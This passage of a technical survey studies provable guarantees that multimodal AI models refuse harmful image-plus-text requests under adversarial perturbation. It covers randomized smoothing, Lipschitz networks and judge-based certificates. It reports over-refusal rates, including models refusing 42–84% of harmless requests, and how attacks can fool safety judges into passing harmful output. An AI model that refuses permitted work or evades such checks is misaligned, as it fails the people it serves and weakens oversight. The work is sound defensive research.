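*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates the least possible error when the attacker can change inputs from either of two equally common classes. If the attacker can move an input from each class to the same point, any classifier gets at least one of them wrong. Matching as many such pairs as possible gives a lower limit on the error.

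Optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another as closely as possible, makes this exact. Each input in one class is matched with an input in the other, and a pair scores 0 if the attacker can make the two inputs identical and 1 otherwise. If the lowest possible average score is *C*, the best classifier has an error rate of (1 − *C*)/2. When every pair scores 0, *C* is 0 and the best classifier does no better than guessing.

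For the two normal groups in the example, an attacker with *r* = 3 can move both means to the midpoint, so the lowest possible average error is 50%. An attacker who can change only harmful requests would need *r* = 6 to do the same. With *r* = 3, this attacker leaves the groups 3 apart, and the lowest possible average error is 6.7%.

A limit on average error may not show how many harmless requests a model must refuse to catch every harmful one. Suppose 100 harmless requests all lie within *r* of one harmful request and far from every other harmful request. The classifier with the fewest errors answers all 101 and makes one mistake. A model that must catch every harmful request has to refuse all 100 harmless ones. The bound of Bhagoji and colleagues therefore shows how much two groups overlap under attack, but a developer with a strict limit on misses needs the separate calculation above.

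They applied the bound to pairs of classes from three image sets, using 2,000 training images per class and L2 attacks. Trained networks did worse than the bound, and the gap grew with the size of the attack. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training stopped converging at an L2 size of 1.5, although only a much larger attack would reduce the best possible classifier to guessing. Some of this gap may be an artefact of the sample size, because a small sample can make classes look further apart than they are. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* also uses optimal transport and adds explicit bounds based on the geometry of high-dimensional data.

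Requiring robustness only for harmful requests also softens the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier sees one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and many weak features that an attacker can reverse. Suppose a model refuses whenever the strong feature or the average of the weak ones indicates harm, and the attacker changes only harmful requests. The model then refuses 95% of harmful requests under attack and answers almost 95% of harmless ones. Its accuracy without an attack is 97.4%. If the attacker could change harmless requests too, then by their argument a classifier with that accuracy would be right on at most about 49% of inputs under attack.

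### Declining to decide

A model can also abstain, passing the request to a person or a stronger check instead of deciding itself. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for classifiers that may abstain, which holds however far an attacker changes an input.

Their algorithm receives *n* labelled examples of ordinary inputs and a batch of *n* unlabelled inputs to classify. An attacker who knows the trained classifier may have replaced any part of the batch. The algorithm works as follows:

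1. It trains a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. It searches the same family of classifiers for one that agrees with the first on every training example but disagrees on many inputs in the batch.
3. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree, then searches again, and stops when it finds no further classifier of this kind.

The proof assumes that the family includes the true rule, which agrees with the trained classifier on the training examples. If the classifier were still wrong on many of the remaining inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, so the search would not have stopped. The algorithm also rejects few ordinary inputs, because it never rejects a training example and ordinary inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples.

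Both the share of errors in the batch and the share of ordinary inputs rejected are, with high probability, at most about

√((2*d*/*n*) log₂(2*n*)).

Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For a very simple family with *d* = 10, getting both rates down to 1% takes about 4.6 million labelled examples and as many batch inputs. With *d* = 1,000, it takes about 600 million of each. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the formula gives no practical guarantee for them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the numbers of labelled examples and batch inputs must both grow at least in proportion to *d*.

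Even a 1% error rate in a batch of 4.6 million allows 46,000 errors, and an attacker may need only one answer. The algorithm must also process a whole batch before it decides, while people expect a chatbot to reply at once. It needs the batch because an attacker who finds an input that a fixed classifier gets wrong can send it repeatedly, and the repetition can be detected only across the batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running such a check daily on an offensive-image detector and flagging the rejected images for inspection. A chatbot's developer could do the same, but the model would already have answered the requests.

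Disputed labels make errors and rejections harder to reduce. If the best classifier in the family is wrong on a share η of inputs, no algorithm can in general push errors plus rejections below the order of √η. Borderline requests have no agreed label, and if they made up 1% of inputs, √η would be 10%.

Later work combines abstention with other advantages. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) shows that abstention and access to the test inputs together reduce the number of training examples needed for robustness to limited perturbations. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are generative tasks in which a defender who does extra computation after the input arrives can withstand attacks that no fixed model with the same training budget can. The tasks are artificial,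 but the proof gives some support for sending doubtful requests to a slower check.

### Detection is about half as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that, with unlimited computing time, detecting altered images instead of classifying them can at most double the radius at which a model is robust. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at radius ε if it labels the original input correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance ε.

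Any such detector yields a classifier that is robust at ε/2. Given an altered input, the classifier runs the detector and uses its label if the detector accepts the input. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 for another input that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that one. The search always succeeds, because the original input is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. For a neural network the search could take impractically long, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier.

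Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to some point within ε/2 of it. It therefore also rejects unaltered inputs on which the classifier is not robust.

The same reasoning applies to one-sided refusal, with refusal in place of rejection. Suppose a model answers unaltered harmless requests and refuses harmful ones under every change up to *r*. We can then build a classifier that labels an altered request harmless if the model answers anything within *r*/2 of it. A harmless request altered by up to *r*/2 is labeled harmless, because the model answers the original. A harmful request altered by the same amount is labeled harmful, because everything within *r*/2 of the altered version is within *r* of the original, and the model refuses all of it.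 This classifier is slow, but it is robust in both directions at *r*/2. One-sided robustness is therefore a weaker goal, but only by a factor of two in the size of the change, the same factor as in the comparison of the two attackers above.

The theorem is useful for checking claims about defenses. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 for changes of L2 size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. Most of the 14 had not been tested against attacks designed to defeat them, and stronger attacks later broke several. Provable results fit the theorem well. The best certified detector at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 37%, and the best certified classifier at 4/255 had 39%. If a developer claims that a model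 refuses harmful images under changes of 8/255 and rarely refuses harmless ones, it makes sense to compare that claim with the best robust classifiers at 4/255.

### Who sends the requests near the line

The main objection to the one-sided view is that people often badly need answers to harmless requests that are close to harmful ones. A nurse may ask what dose of a drug is fatal, or a parent may send a photograph of a berry and ask how poisonous it is. The harm done by a one-sided guarantee falls entirely on people like these. The abstention theorem doesn't protect them either, because it limits rejections only for inputs that resemble the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves warn that rejections can do harm when they fall unevenly on different groups.

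The usual reply is that such requests are rare, and recent measurements support this, at least for images. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard, a separate model that checks requests and replies. On two sets of harmless text prompts chosen to look risky, its versions blocked 6% to 15% on average. On real harmless traffic, they blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of text queries but only 0.11% to 0.60% of multimodal ones.

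These averages can hide a high rate of blocked requests for a few people. If 1% of harmless requests came from people whose work involves nearly harmful material, and the guard blocked half of those and no other harmless requests, the overall rate would be only 0.5%. The averages also don't reflect any robustness guarantee. If harmless scores were normally distributed, a rate of 0.6% would rise to 6.5% once the guard had to withstand an attacker who could shift a score by one standard deviation, and to 30% for a shift of two.

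Zhang and colleagues measured both errors on requests near the line. They sent 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding text requests and 655 harmful ones to 17 open models, some with their reasoning mode both on and off, which made 22 settings. The table shows some of the results when a blank white image came with each request:

| Setting | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
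| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning on | 6.2% | 22.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning on | 2.4% | 39.3% |

Every setting that missed fewer than 5% of the harmful requests refused at least 42% of the harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the separation between the two groups. On text alone, it ranged from 0.94 to 2.54, compared with 6 in the worked example. At 2.54, a model that missed only one harmful request in 10,000 would refuse about 88% of these harmless requests, even without an attack. If it missed 5% of the harmful requests, it would refuse about 19% of the harmless ones. The test set is deliberately difficult, so ordinary requests should be much easier to separate.

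The blank image affected the models unpredictably. With it, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 74.1% of harmless requests, up from 40.0%, while MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning on refused 3.0%, down from 22.9%. Ordinary photographs had similar effects in most settings. Where the blank image clearly changed refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, the two rates always moved in the same direction, which suggests that the image mainly changed how readily the model refused. A developer who uses text alone to set the balance between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones may therefore get quite a different balance once users attach images.

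*DUAL-Bench* (2025) uses images that contain written instructions, some harmless and some harmful. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests 12 audio models and scores each by the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, so a model that refuses everything scores zero.

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the image was blank and the text determined whether each request was harmful, so the false refusals don't show that harmful and harmless images are too close together. One of the test questions was how to create a convincing online persona for a harmless prank, which most people would recognise as innocent. A model that understood the text better could refuse requests like this less often without missing more harmful ones, even with the same vision encoder.

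## How far a certificate reaches, and how dimension limits it

A developer who promises refusal within a radius needs a proof, called a certificate, because testing shows only that particular attacks failed. Exact methods turn a network into a system of constraints and search for a perturbation that changes the decision. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that none of these methods had scaled past networks with about 100,000 units.

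Two other approaches work on networks large enough for ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes. Randomized smoothing classifies noisy copies of the input and picks the most common answer, and Lipschitz networks limit how fast the model's scores can change as the input changes. Researchers compare the two by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a system classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius.

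### A vote over noisy copies

Smoothing starts with any classifier, called the base classifier. To classify an image, the system makes many copies and adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. It then runs the base classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer.

Cohen and colleagues proved how far an attacker must move the image to change the winner. Suppose there are two classes, and the winner would get a share *p* of the votes if the system could try all possible noise. Then no perturbation with an L2 size below

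σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

changes the outcome. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, this certified radius is 1.16. With more classes, the radius is half of σ times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the winner's share and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's.

The proof works because moving an image by δ moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, so the old and new clouds differ only in the direction of δ. If the shift is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily. Most noisy copies of the attacked image could then just as well have come from the original, and the base classifier, which receives only the copy, gives it the same label whichever image it came from.

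The worst base classifier for the defender has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, so its decision region is the same half-space as in the isoperimetric inequality. Its vote share falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the L2 size of the shift. In the worst case, a shift of 0.5 lowers the example's 99% share to 91%, a shift of 1 lowers it to 63%, and a shift of 1.16 ties the vote.

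This argument holds for any base classifier, including a network of any size or design. The radius is also the largest that can be proved from the vote share alone, because for any larger perturbation, some base classifier has the same vote share on the original image but a different winning class on the perturbed one.

### The cost of counting votes

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it from a sample of *n* noisy copies. If all *n* copies agree, the most it can conclude with 99.9% confidence is that *p* is at least 0.001^(1/*n*), because a class with a smaller share would win every vote less than one time in a thousand. That puts a ceiling on the radius, even for a base classifier that gives the same answer everywhere:

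| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lowest plausible share | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in computing adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by 8/255 amounts to an L2 distance of 12.2, and certifying a radius that large at this noise level would take more than 10¹³⁰ noisy copies of the image. Certifying it with 100,000 copies would need noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel value.

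Certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero at the ceiling. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) list these "waterfalls" among the main problems with smoothing. The summary table in the 2019 paper wrongly lists a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2 for a model with σ = 0.5. With the 100,000 copies used, that model cannot certify any radius above 1.91, so the figure presumably belongs to the model with σ = 1.

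Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. A plain prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system gave no answer for 12% of images at that sample size, compared with 1% at 10,000 copies. An attacker can also prevent an answer by moving an image close to the edge of its radius, where the vote is nearly even. If the system refuses requests whenever the vote is unclear, these cases may block harmless requests but won't let harmful ones through.

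The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that even a false certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that greater confidence requires many more copies. The second point seems overstated, because when all copies agree, cutting the allowed error from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many copies for the same radius. The tens of thousands of model runs that smoothing already needs per image are a much bigger obstacle.

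### What the noise does to accuracy

More noise gives larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. In the 2019 ImageNet experiments, accuracy on unattacked images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

These figures are for base classifiers trained on noisy images. Smoothing hardly works without that training. When Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) smoothed ordinary networks in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, accuracy for the median ImageNet class fell from 78% without noise to 10% at σ = 0.25 and to zero at σ = 0.5.

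Noise also affects some classes much more than others. On CIFAR-10, for models trained with noise, accuracy ranged from 68% for the worst class to 93% for the best at σ = 0.12, and from 21% to 73% at σ = 1. Mohapatra and colleagues explain this geometrically. They prove that smoothing shrinks any decision region of limited extent once the noise is large enough.

In high dimensions, noise can make a class lose almost every vote, even for an image at the centre of its region. Noise with σ = 0.5 on 150,528 values almost always has a length close to 194. If the class's region fits inside a ball of radius less than 194, nearly every noisy copy of that image lands outside the region. The smallest ball containing the whole cube of possible images also has a radius of about 194. The base classifier's regions therefore have to extend far beyond the real images, so it has to train on noisy copies.

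Smoothing can make a model answer harmful images it would otherwise have refused if those images form a limited region surrounded by images the model answers. If the model instead answers only within a limited region and refuses everywhere else, smoothing adds false refusals.

Mohapatra and colleagues also calculated the average certified radius on CIFAR-10, counting misclassified images as zero. It rose from 0.28 at σ = 0.12 to 0.51 at σ = 0.5, then fell to 0.32 at σ = 3. The average for correctly classified images alone kept rising, to 1.80, so leaving out the errors makes heavy noise look better than it is.

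### Where dimension enters

The smoothing formula does not depend on dimension, so a vote share of 99% at σ = 0.5 certifies an L2 radius of 1.16 for an image of any size. Dimension becomes a problem with L-infinity attacks, which can change every value at once.

L2 and L-infinity belong to a family of measures called Lp. The Lp size of a change is the *p*-th root of the sum of the *p*-th powers of the changes to each value, so a higher *p* gives more weight to the largest changes. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise that is drawn independently for each of *d* values from the same distribution. For a broad class of such distributions, they proved that when *p* is above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to

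1/*d*^(1/2 − 1/*p*).

For L4 the divisor is the fourth root of *d*, which is about 20 for a 224 by 224 colour image. For L-infinity it is the square root of *d*, which is about 388 for the same image.

A base classifier that looks only at the average of all *d* values shows where the square root comes from. Averaging shrinks the noise from σ to σ/√*d*, but an attacker who raises every value by ε also raises the average by ε. The averaged noise is close to normal for any noise distribution with a finite standard deviation, so the attacker overturns a vote share of *P* once ε exceeds about Φ⁻¹(*P*)σ/√*d*. A certificate based on the vote share alone has to allow for this classifier, so the same limit applies to it. With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 99.9%, the limit is about 1/255, or one grey level.

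For normally distributed noise, the L-infinity radius is the L2 radius divided by √*d*, as Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal note in their 2023 survey, *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*. Changing the noise distribution can improve the constant, but Kumar and colleagues proved that no distribution in the class their theorem covers makes the radius shrink more slowly as *d* grows.

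Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, so raising an image's resolution need not make it harder to certify. For the digits that Shafahi and colleagues enlarged by repeating each pixel in a *b* by *b* block, averaging each block lets a classifier tolerate *b* times as much noise. The L2 radius and √*d* both grow by a factor of *b*, so the L-infinity radius stays the same. Real photographs are less repetitive, so the benefit is probably smaller. The L-infinity radius shrinks in full proportion to 1/√*d* only when the extra values don't help the model tolerate more noise.

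### A limit for L2 that needs care

*Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) extended the negative results to L2, for any continuous noise symmetric about zero. The smoothing formula gives the same L2 radius in every dimension, which contradicts the common summary of this result as showing that the radius shrinks as one over the square root of the dimension.

The bound itself, apart from a tiny correction to the vote share, is

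*r* < (5/√*d*) × ℓ,

where ℓ is the length that the noise stays below with a probability equal to the winner's vote share. In high dimensions, normal noise has a length of about σ√*d*. The two square roots cancel, leaving a limit of about 5σ, whatever the dimension. With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 99.9%, the bound for a 224 by 224 image is 2.51, while the smoothing formula certifies 1.55.

The radius shrinks only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as the dimension grows. In one illustration, Wu and colleagues used σ = 1/√*d*, which keeps the length near 1. For a 224 by 224 image, that is noise of about two thirds of a grey level per value, far less than anyone uses in practice.

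On this reading, the theorem describes how much noise is needed to certify a given radius. Certifying a radius of 12.2 requires noise with a length of about 940, or 2.4 per value, when no possible image is longer than 388. Other symmetric noise can't do much better here than normally distributed noise. The theorem doesn't settle whether a model can still recognise anything under so much noise, which depends on the images and the training. Wu and colleagues say that training on noisy images can ease some of the limits in practice.

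### Limits on the method and limits on every method

These dimension results concern what can be proved from a vote share, and the sampling ceiling applies only to methods that sample. The smoothed classifier may be more robust than its certificate guarantees, and a different kind of certificate may guarantee more. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a classifier that checks a single pixel value. If the value is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, no L-infinity change below 0.5 can alter the decision in any number of dimensions, and anyone who knows the rule can see this without sampling.

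No method can correctly certify a radius larger than the distance to the nearest input that gets a different decision. In the Gaussian example with a miss rate of one in a thousand, that distance is at most 3.09 for half of all harmful requests.

### Attempts to stretch the radius

Súkeník and colleagues show that high dimension leaves almost no room to use less noise near a decision boundary, where noise does the most damage, and more elsewhere. For images with 196,608 values and a vote share of 99.9%, an image whose noise level is below 99.4% of the original's cannot be certified, however close it is to the original.

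This is because the length of the noise in that many dimensions is about 443σ and typically varies by only 0.7σ, so changing σ by 1% shifts the length by six times its usual variation. A base classifier could use that shift to recognise the noise level and vote differently at each level, and a proof that assumes nothing about the base classifier has to allow for that. Still, Súkeník and colleagues designed a valid scheme with slowly varying noise, which eased some of the problems of smoothing on small images.

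Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the limit by taking a second vote with a different noise distribution. The worst-case classifier for the first vote would win a predictable share of the second, so if the measured share is different, the proof can rule that classifier out. Under what they call mild assumptions, the certified L2 radius can then grow in proportion to √*d*, which would be enough to stop the L-infinity radius from shrinking. Kumari and colleagues note that the second vote requires more computation, a complaint they make about most improvements to smoothing.

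Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split each image in two. From every 2 by 2 block of pixels, one half-image takes the pixels on one diagonal and the other takes the rest. Separate classifiers vote on noisy copies of each half, and the system adds up their vote shares. If the two halves give the winner shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the certified radius is at least

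(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) + Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

When the shares are equal, this is √2 times the ordinary radius for the same noise. The radius is larger because an attacker has to overturn the combined vote, so the L2 sizes of the changes to the two halves must add up to some total *s*. The smallest overall change that reaches *s* splits it equally between the halves and has an L2 size of *s*/√2.

Dual smoothing improves the constant by about 41% but doesn't change how the limit depends on dimension. If neighbouring pixels were exact copies, it would arguably gain nothing, since a classifier that sees the whole image could tolerate √2 times as much noise by averaging each pair. With one training method in Xia and colleagues' experiments, dual smoothing at σ = 0.18 classified 69.2% of unattacked ImageNet images correctly, against 64.8% for ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.25, which is about √2 times as much noise.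 Dual smoothing therefore still has some benefit, perhaps because two classifiers vote instead of one.

### Networks whose scores change slowly

Smoothing can also be described as a limit on how fast a score changes. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (October 2026), explains that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, whatever the base classifier. Lipschitz networks have the same kind of limit built into their design, so they need no noise or votes.

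Suppose a network gives each class a score, and its list of scores has a Lipschitz constant *L*. An input change of L2 size *r* then moves the list by at most *Lr*. The margin is the winning score minus the runner-up's. To reduce it most efficiently, an attacker lowers the winning score and raises the other by the same amount. If each moves by *a*, the list moves by √2*a* and the margin falls by 2*a*, so the margin can fall by at most √2 times the movement of the list, or √2*Lr*. The winner therefore stays the same for every change smaller than

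margin / (√2*L*).

One run of the network gives the margin, and *L* is known in advance. With *L* = 1, a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2, and a radius of 1 requires a margin of 1.41. For a two-way decision based on a single score, such as whether to refuse, the radius is the score's distance from the threshold divided by *L*, without the √2.

A large margin guarantees little robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues plot an example in which an ordinary network classifies a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network certifies a radius of 0.24 for the same image.

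Most standard networks without attention have a finite Lipschitz constant. The easiest way to estimate it is to multiply the constants of the layers, but the result can be far too high. If one layer stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks another to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse, the two layers together leave every distance unchanged. The product of their constants is still 100, which makes the certificate a hundred times too small.

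Designers avoid this waste with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, trains its matrices by moving them only along the set of orthogonal matrices. It shifts some features one position up, down, left or right to combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. Its only nonlinear step between layers replaces some values with their absolute values. None of these operations can increase the distance between two inputs.

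The largest version has two billion parameters. Hu and colleagues trained one model for each of two radii on ImageNet. The model for an L2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14, has a certified accuracy of 41.2% and a clean accuracy of 57.0%. The model for radius 1 has a certified accuracy of 22.4% and a clean accuracy of 41.0%. The best earlier Lipschitz result they list at radius 1 had a certified accuracy of 14.2% and a clean accuracy of 18.8%.

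Making the network larger still seems to help. On a subset of 400 classes, widening it from 1,024 to 4,096 features raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 brought no further gain. More training data also helps, though slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

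Hu and colleagues describe these guarantees as deterministic, unlike those from smoothing. That is true of the theorem, but a program that applies it uses rounded numbers. Brau and colleagues report that a formal check of an earlier Lipschitz certifier found serious flaws. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58 even though attacks succeeded within that distance. A common method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and makes the certified radius too large. LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that whether its constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole system.

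### Why attention has no finite constant

LipNeXt avoids attention, the core operation of transformers, which include most language models and many vision encoders. Attention replaces each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens, and the weights depend on products between tokens. The input therefore determines both the values being averaged and their weights, so the output can change arbitrarily fast as the input changes when the tokens are large.

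An example with three single-number tokens, *q*, *c* and −*c*, shows this. The attention weights for *q* are proportional to *e* raised to the product of *q* with each token. At *q* = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. If *q* rises slightly, the weight on *c* grows and the weight on −*c* shrinks, and the output rises (1 + 2*c*²)/3 times as fast as *q*. That rate is 1 when *c* = 1, 67 when *c* = 10 and 6,667 when *c* = 100, and no finite constant bounds it for every *c*.

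Pixel values are bounded, so attention can have a finite Lipschitz constant over the inputs that occur, but it is hard to find a bound on that constant small enough to give a useful certified radius. Some researchers have replaced attention's dot products with squared distances, but the resulting bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Others have replaced nearly every part of the transformer with a substitute whose constant is known. Brau and colleagues say these designs are better suited to making training stable, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design without attention. Smoothing works with any base classifier, so it is currently the more practical method for models built on transformers.

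### How large the certified changes are

The table lists results on ImageNet. The last two columns express each radius for a 224 by 224 colour image, first as an equal change to all 150,528 values, then as the number of values that could change by 8/255 if the rest stayed fixed.

| L2 radius | System | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Equal change to every value | Values that could change by 8/255 |
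|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | 0.09/255 | 20 |
| 0.5 | Cohen and colleagues | 67% | 49% | 0.33/255 | 254 |
| 0.5 | Xia and colleagues | 69.2% | 58.4% | 0.33/255 | 254 |
| 1 | Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 37% | 0.66/255 | 1,016 |
| 1 | Xia and colleagues | 59.2% | 44.1% | 0.66/255 | 1,016 |
| 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | 0.66/255 | 1,016 |
| 2 | Xia and colleagues | 54.0% | 29.0% | 1.3/255 | 4,064 |
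| 3 | Cohen and colleagues | 44% | 12% | 2.0/255 | 9,144 |

At radius 1, smoothing certifies about twice as many images as the best Lipschitz network, but it requires running the model many thousands of times per image. Both smoothing studies tested only 500 images, so their percentages have a margin of error of about four points.

Better training accounts for part of the progress since 2019. Salman, Li and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% by training the smoothed classifier on adversarial examples (*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, 2019).

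Larger pretrained models have raised certified accuracy above the smoothing results in the table. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before a large classifier voted, and certified 71% at radius 0.5. When Xia and colleagues tried this kind of denoising with a much smaller classifier, ordinary smoothing certified only 46.2%, so much of the gain apparently depends on the classifier.

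If every value changes by the same amount, even the largest radius in the table covers a change of only two grey levels, a quarter of the usual 8/255 limit. Large changes to a few pixels can also exceed the radius. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values from 0 to 1, which has an L2 size of 1.73. A radius of 1 doesn't cover that change, and a radius of 2 covers it for only one pixel.

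Smaller images are easier to certify against a given change per value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74, which is within the range of existing certificates. With extra generated training data, LipNeXt reaches 55.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 108/255, equivalent to changing every value by about 2/255. Certificates therefore cover less at the resolutions multimodal models use than results on small images suggest.

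### Stable decisions can be wrong

A certificate proves that a decision is stable, but the decision may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood of that input. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by checking decisions against the labels on test images, but a deployed model's inputs have no labels. If the model wrongly answers a harmful request, a certificate for that decision proves only that it would also answer every version of the request within the neighbourhood.

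Certificates can still be useful in deployment. If the decision on a received image is certified at radius *r*, every image within *r* of it gets the same decision, so an attacker who altered the original by less than *r* cannot have changed the outcome. A cautious system could refuse unless it can certify the decision to answer.

The ImageNet results suggest how many correct answers a model would lose by refusing whatever it can't certify. At radius 1, LipNeXt is right on 41.0% of images but can certify only 22.4%, so it would lose about 45% of its correct answers. The smoothed classifiers of Xia and colleagues would lose about 26%. Lost answers to harmless requests would be false refusals, and they would occur even when nobody is attacking.

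## Certificates for refusal in models that read images and text

Seferis and colleagues apply randomized smoothing to a multimodal model paired with a judge that labels its replies harmful or harmless. They keep the text fixed, run the model on many noisy copies of the image and take the majority label. When that label is harmless, the usual smoothing radius applies: σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where *p* is the share of harmless replies.

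The certificate covers harmless replies, which include refusals but also useless answers. For example, if noise makes the picture unreadable, a reply that it can't be read counts as harmless.

The vote also produces a label rather than the reply the user expects. At the edge of the radius, the share of harmless replies can fall to almost one half, so a reply picked at random could be harmful nearly half the time. A system would have to discard the replies labelled harmful and pick from the rest. The user's safety then depends on the judge having labelled that one reply correctly, which the vote doesn't guarantee.

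### When the judge is wrong

Seferis and colleagues correct the vote for a judge that mislabels a share *e* of replies, with *e* below one half. If the judge labels a share *q* of replies harmless, the true harmless share is

*p* = (*q* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

With *q* = 95% and *e* = 2%, *p* is 96.9%. The correction increases any share that is already above one half, so ignoring the judge's errors only makes the certified radius smaller. They conclude that the uncorrected radius is valid even when *e* is unknown.

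This depends on the judge being equally likely to err in both directions. Suppose instead that it never flags a harmless reply but passes 30% of harmful ones. If 43% of the replies are harmless, the judge is wrong about only 17% of them, but it labels 60% harmless, so the system certifies that most replies are harmless when most are harmful.

This problem has much less effect when the vote is nearly unanimous. If the same judge labels 99% of replies harmless, the true share is 98.6%, and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls only from 1.16 to 1.09.

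*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automatic judges with human labels on replies from four models under several attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. But people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and they found just 1,437 of 6,642 harmful. The audit therefore mainly measures false alarms, which shrink certificates and cause false refusals but are less dangerous than missed harmful replies. It can't measure how often that first judge passed a harmful reply, though it cites an earlier study in which optimized attacks could make judges label every harmful output safe.

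### A test on LLaVA

Seferis and colleagues tested their method on LLaVA 1.6, an open multimodal model, with a smaller language model, Gemma 2, as the judge. They took the harmful prompts from the 2024 study by Qi and colleagues. These ranged from a request for a post claiming that the earth is flat to a request for instructions for robbing a bank. They used up to 10,000 noisy copies of each prompt, with a noise level of σ = 0.5.

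With 100 copies, the average certified radius was about half of that with 10,000 copies. The largest possible radii with those numbers of copies are 0.75 and 1.60, so the first is also about half the second. We would expect this if the model's replies to most prompts were almost all harmless. Even a radius of 1.60 allows a change of only about one grey level per value in a 224 by 224 image.

For one of the prompts shown, certification failed because most of the replies were harmful. Smoothing can stabilize a model's refusal but can't create one. A system could still refuse whenever the judge labels most of the replies, or even a small share of them, harmful.

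Processing 50 copies on four A100 processors took about 1.6 seconds, roughly as long as a single ordinary reply, because the processors handle the copies in parallel. Processing 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took about 38. At that pace, 10,000 would take more than six minutes.

### Why separate certificates do not combine
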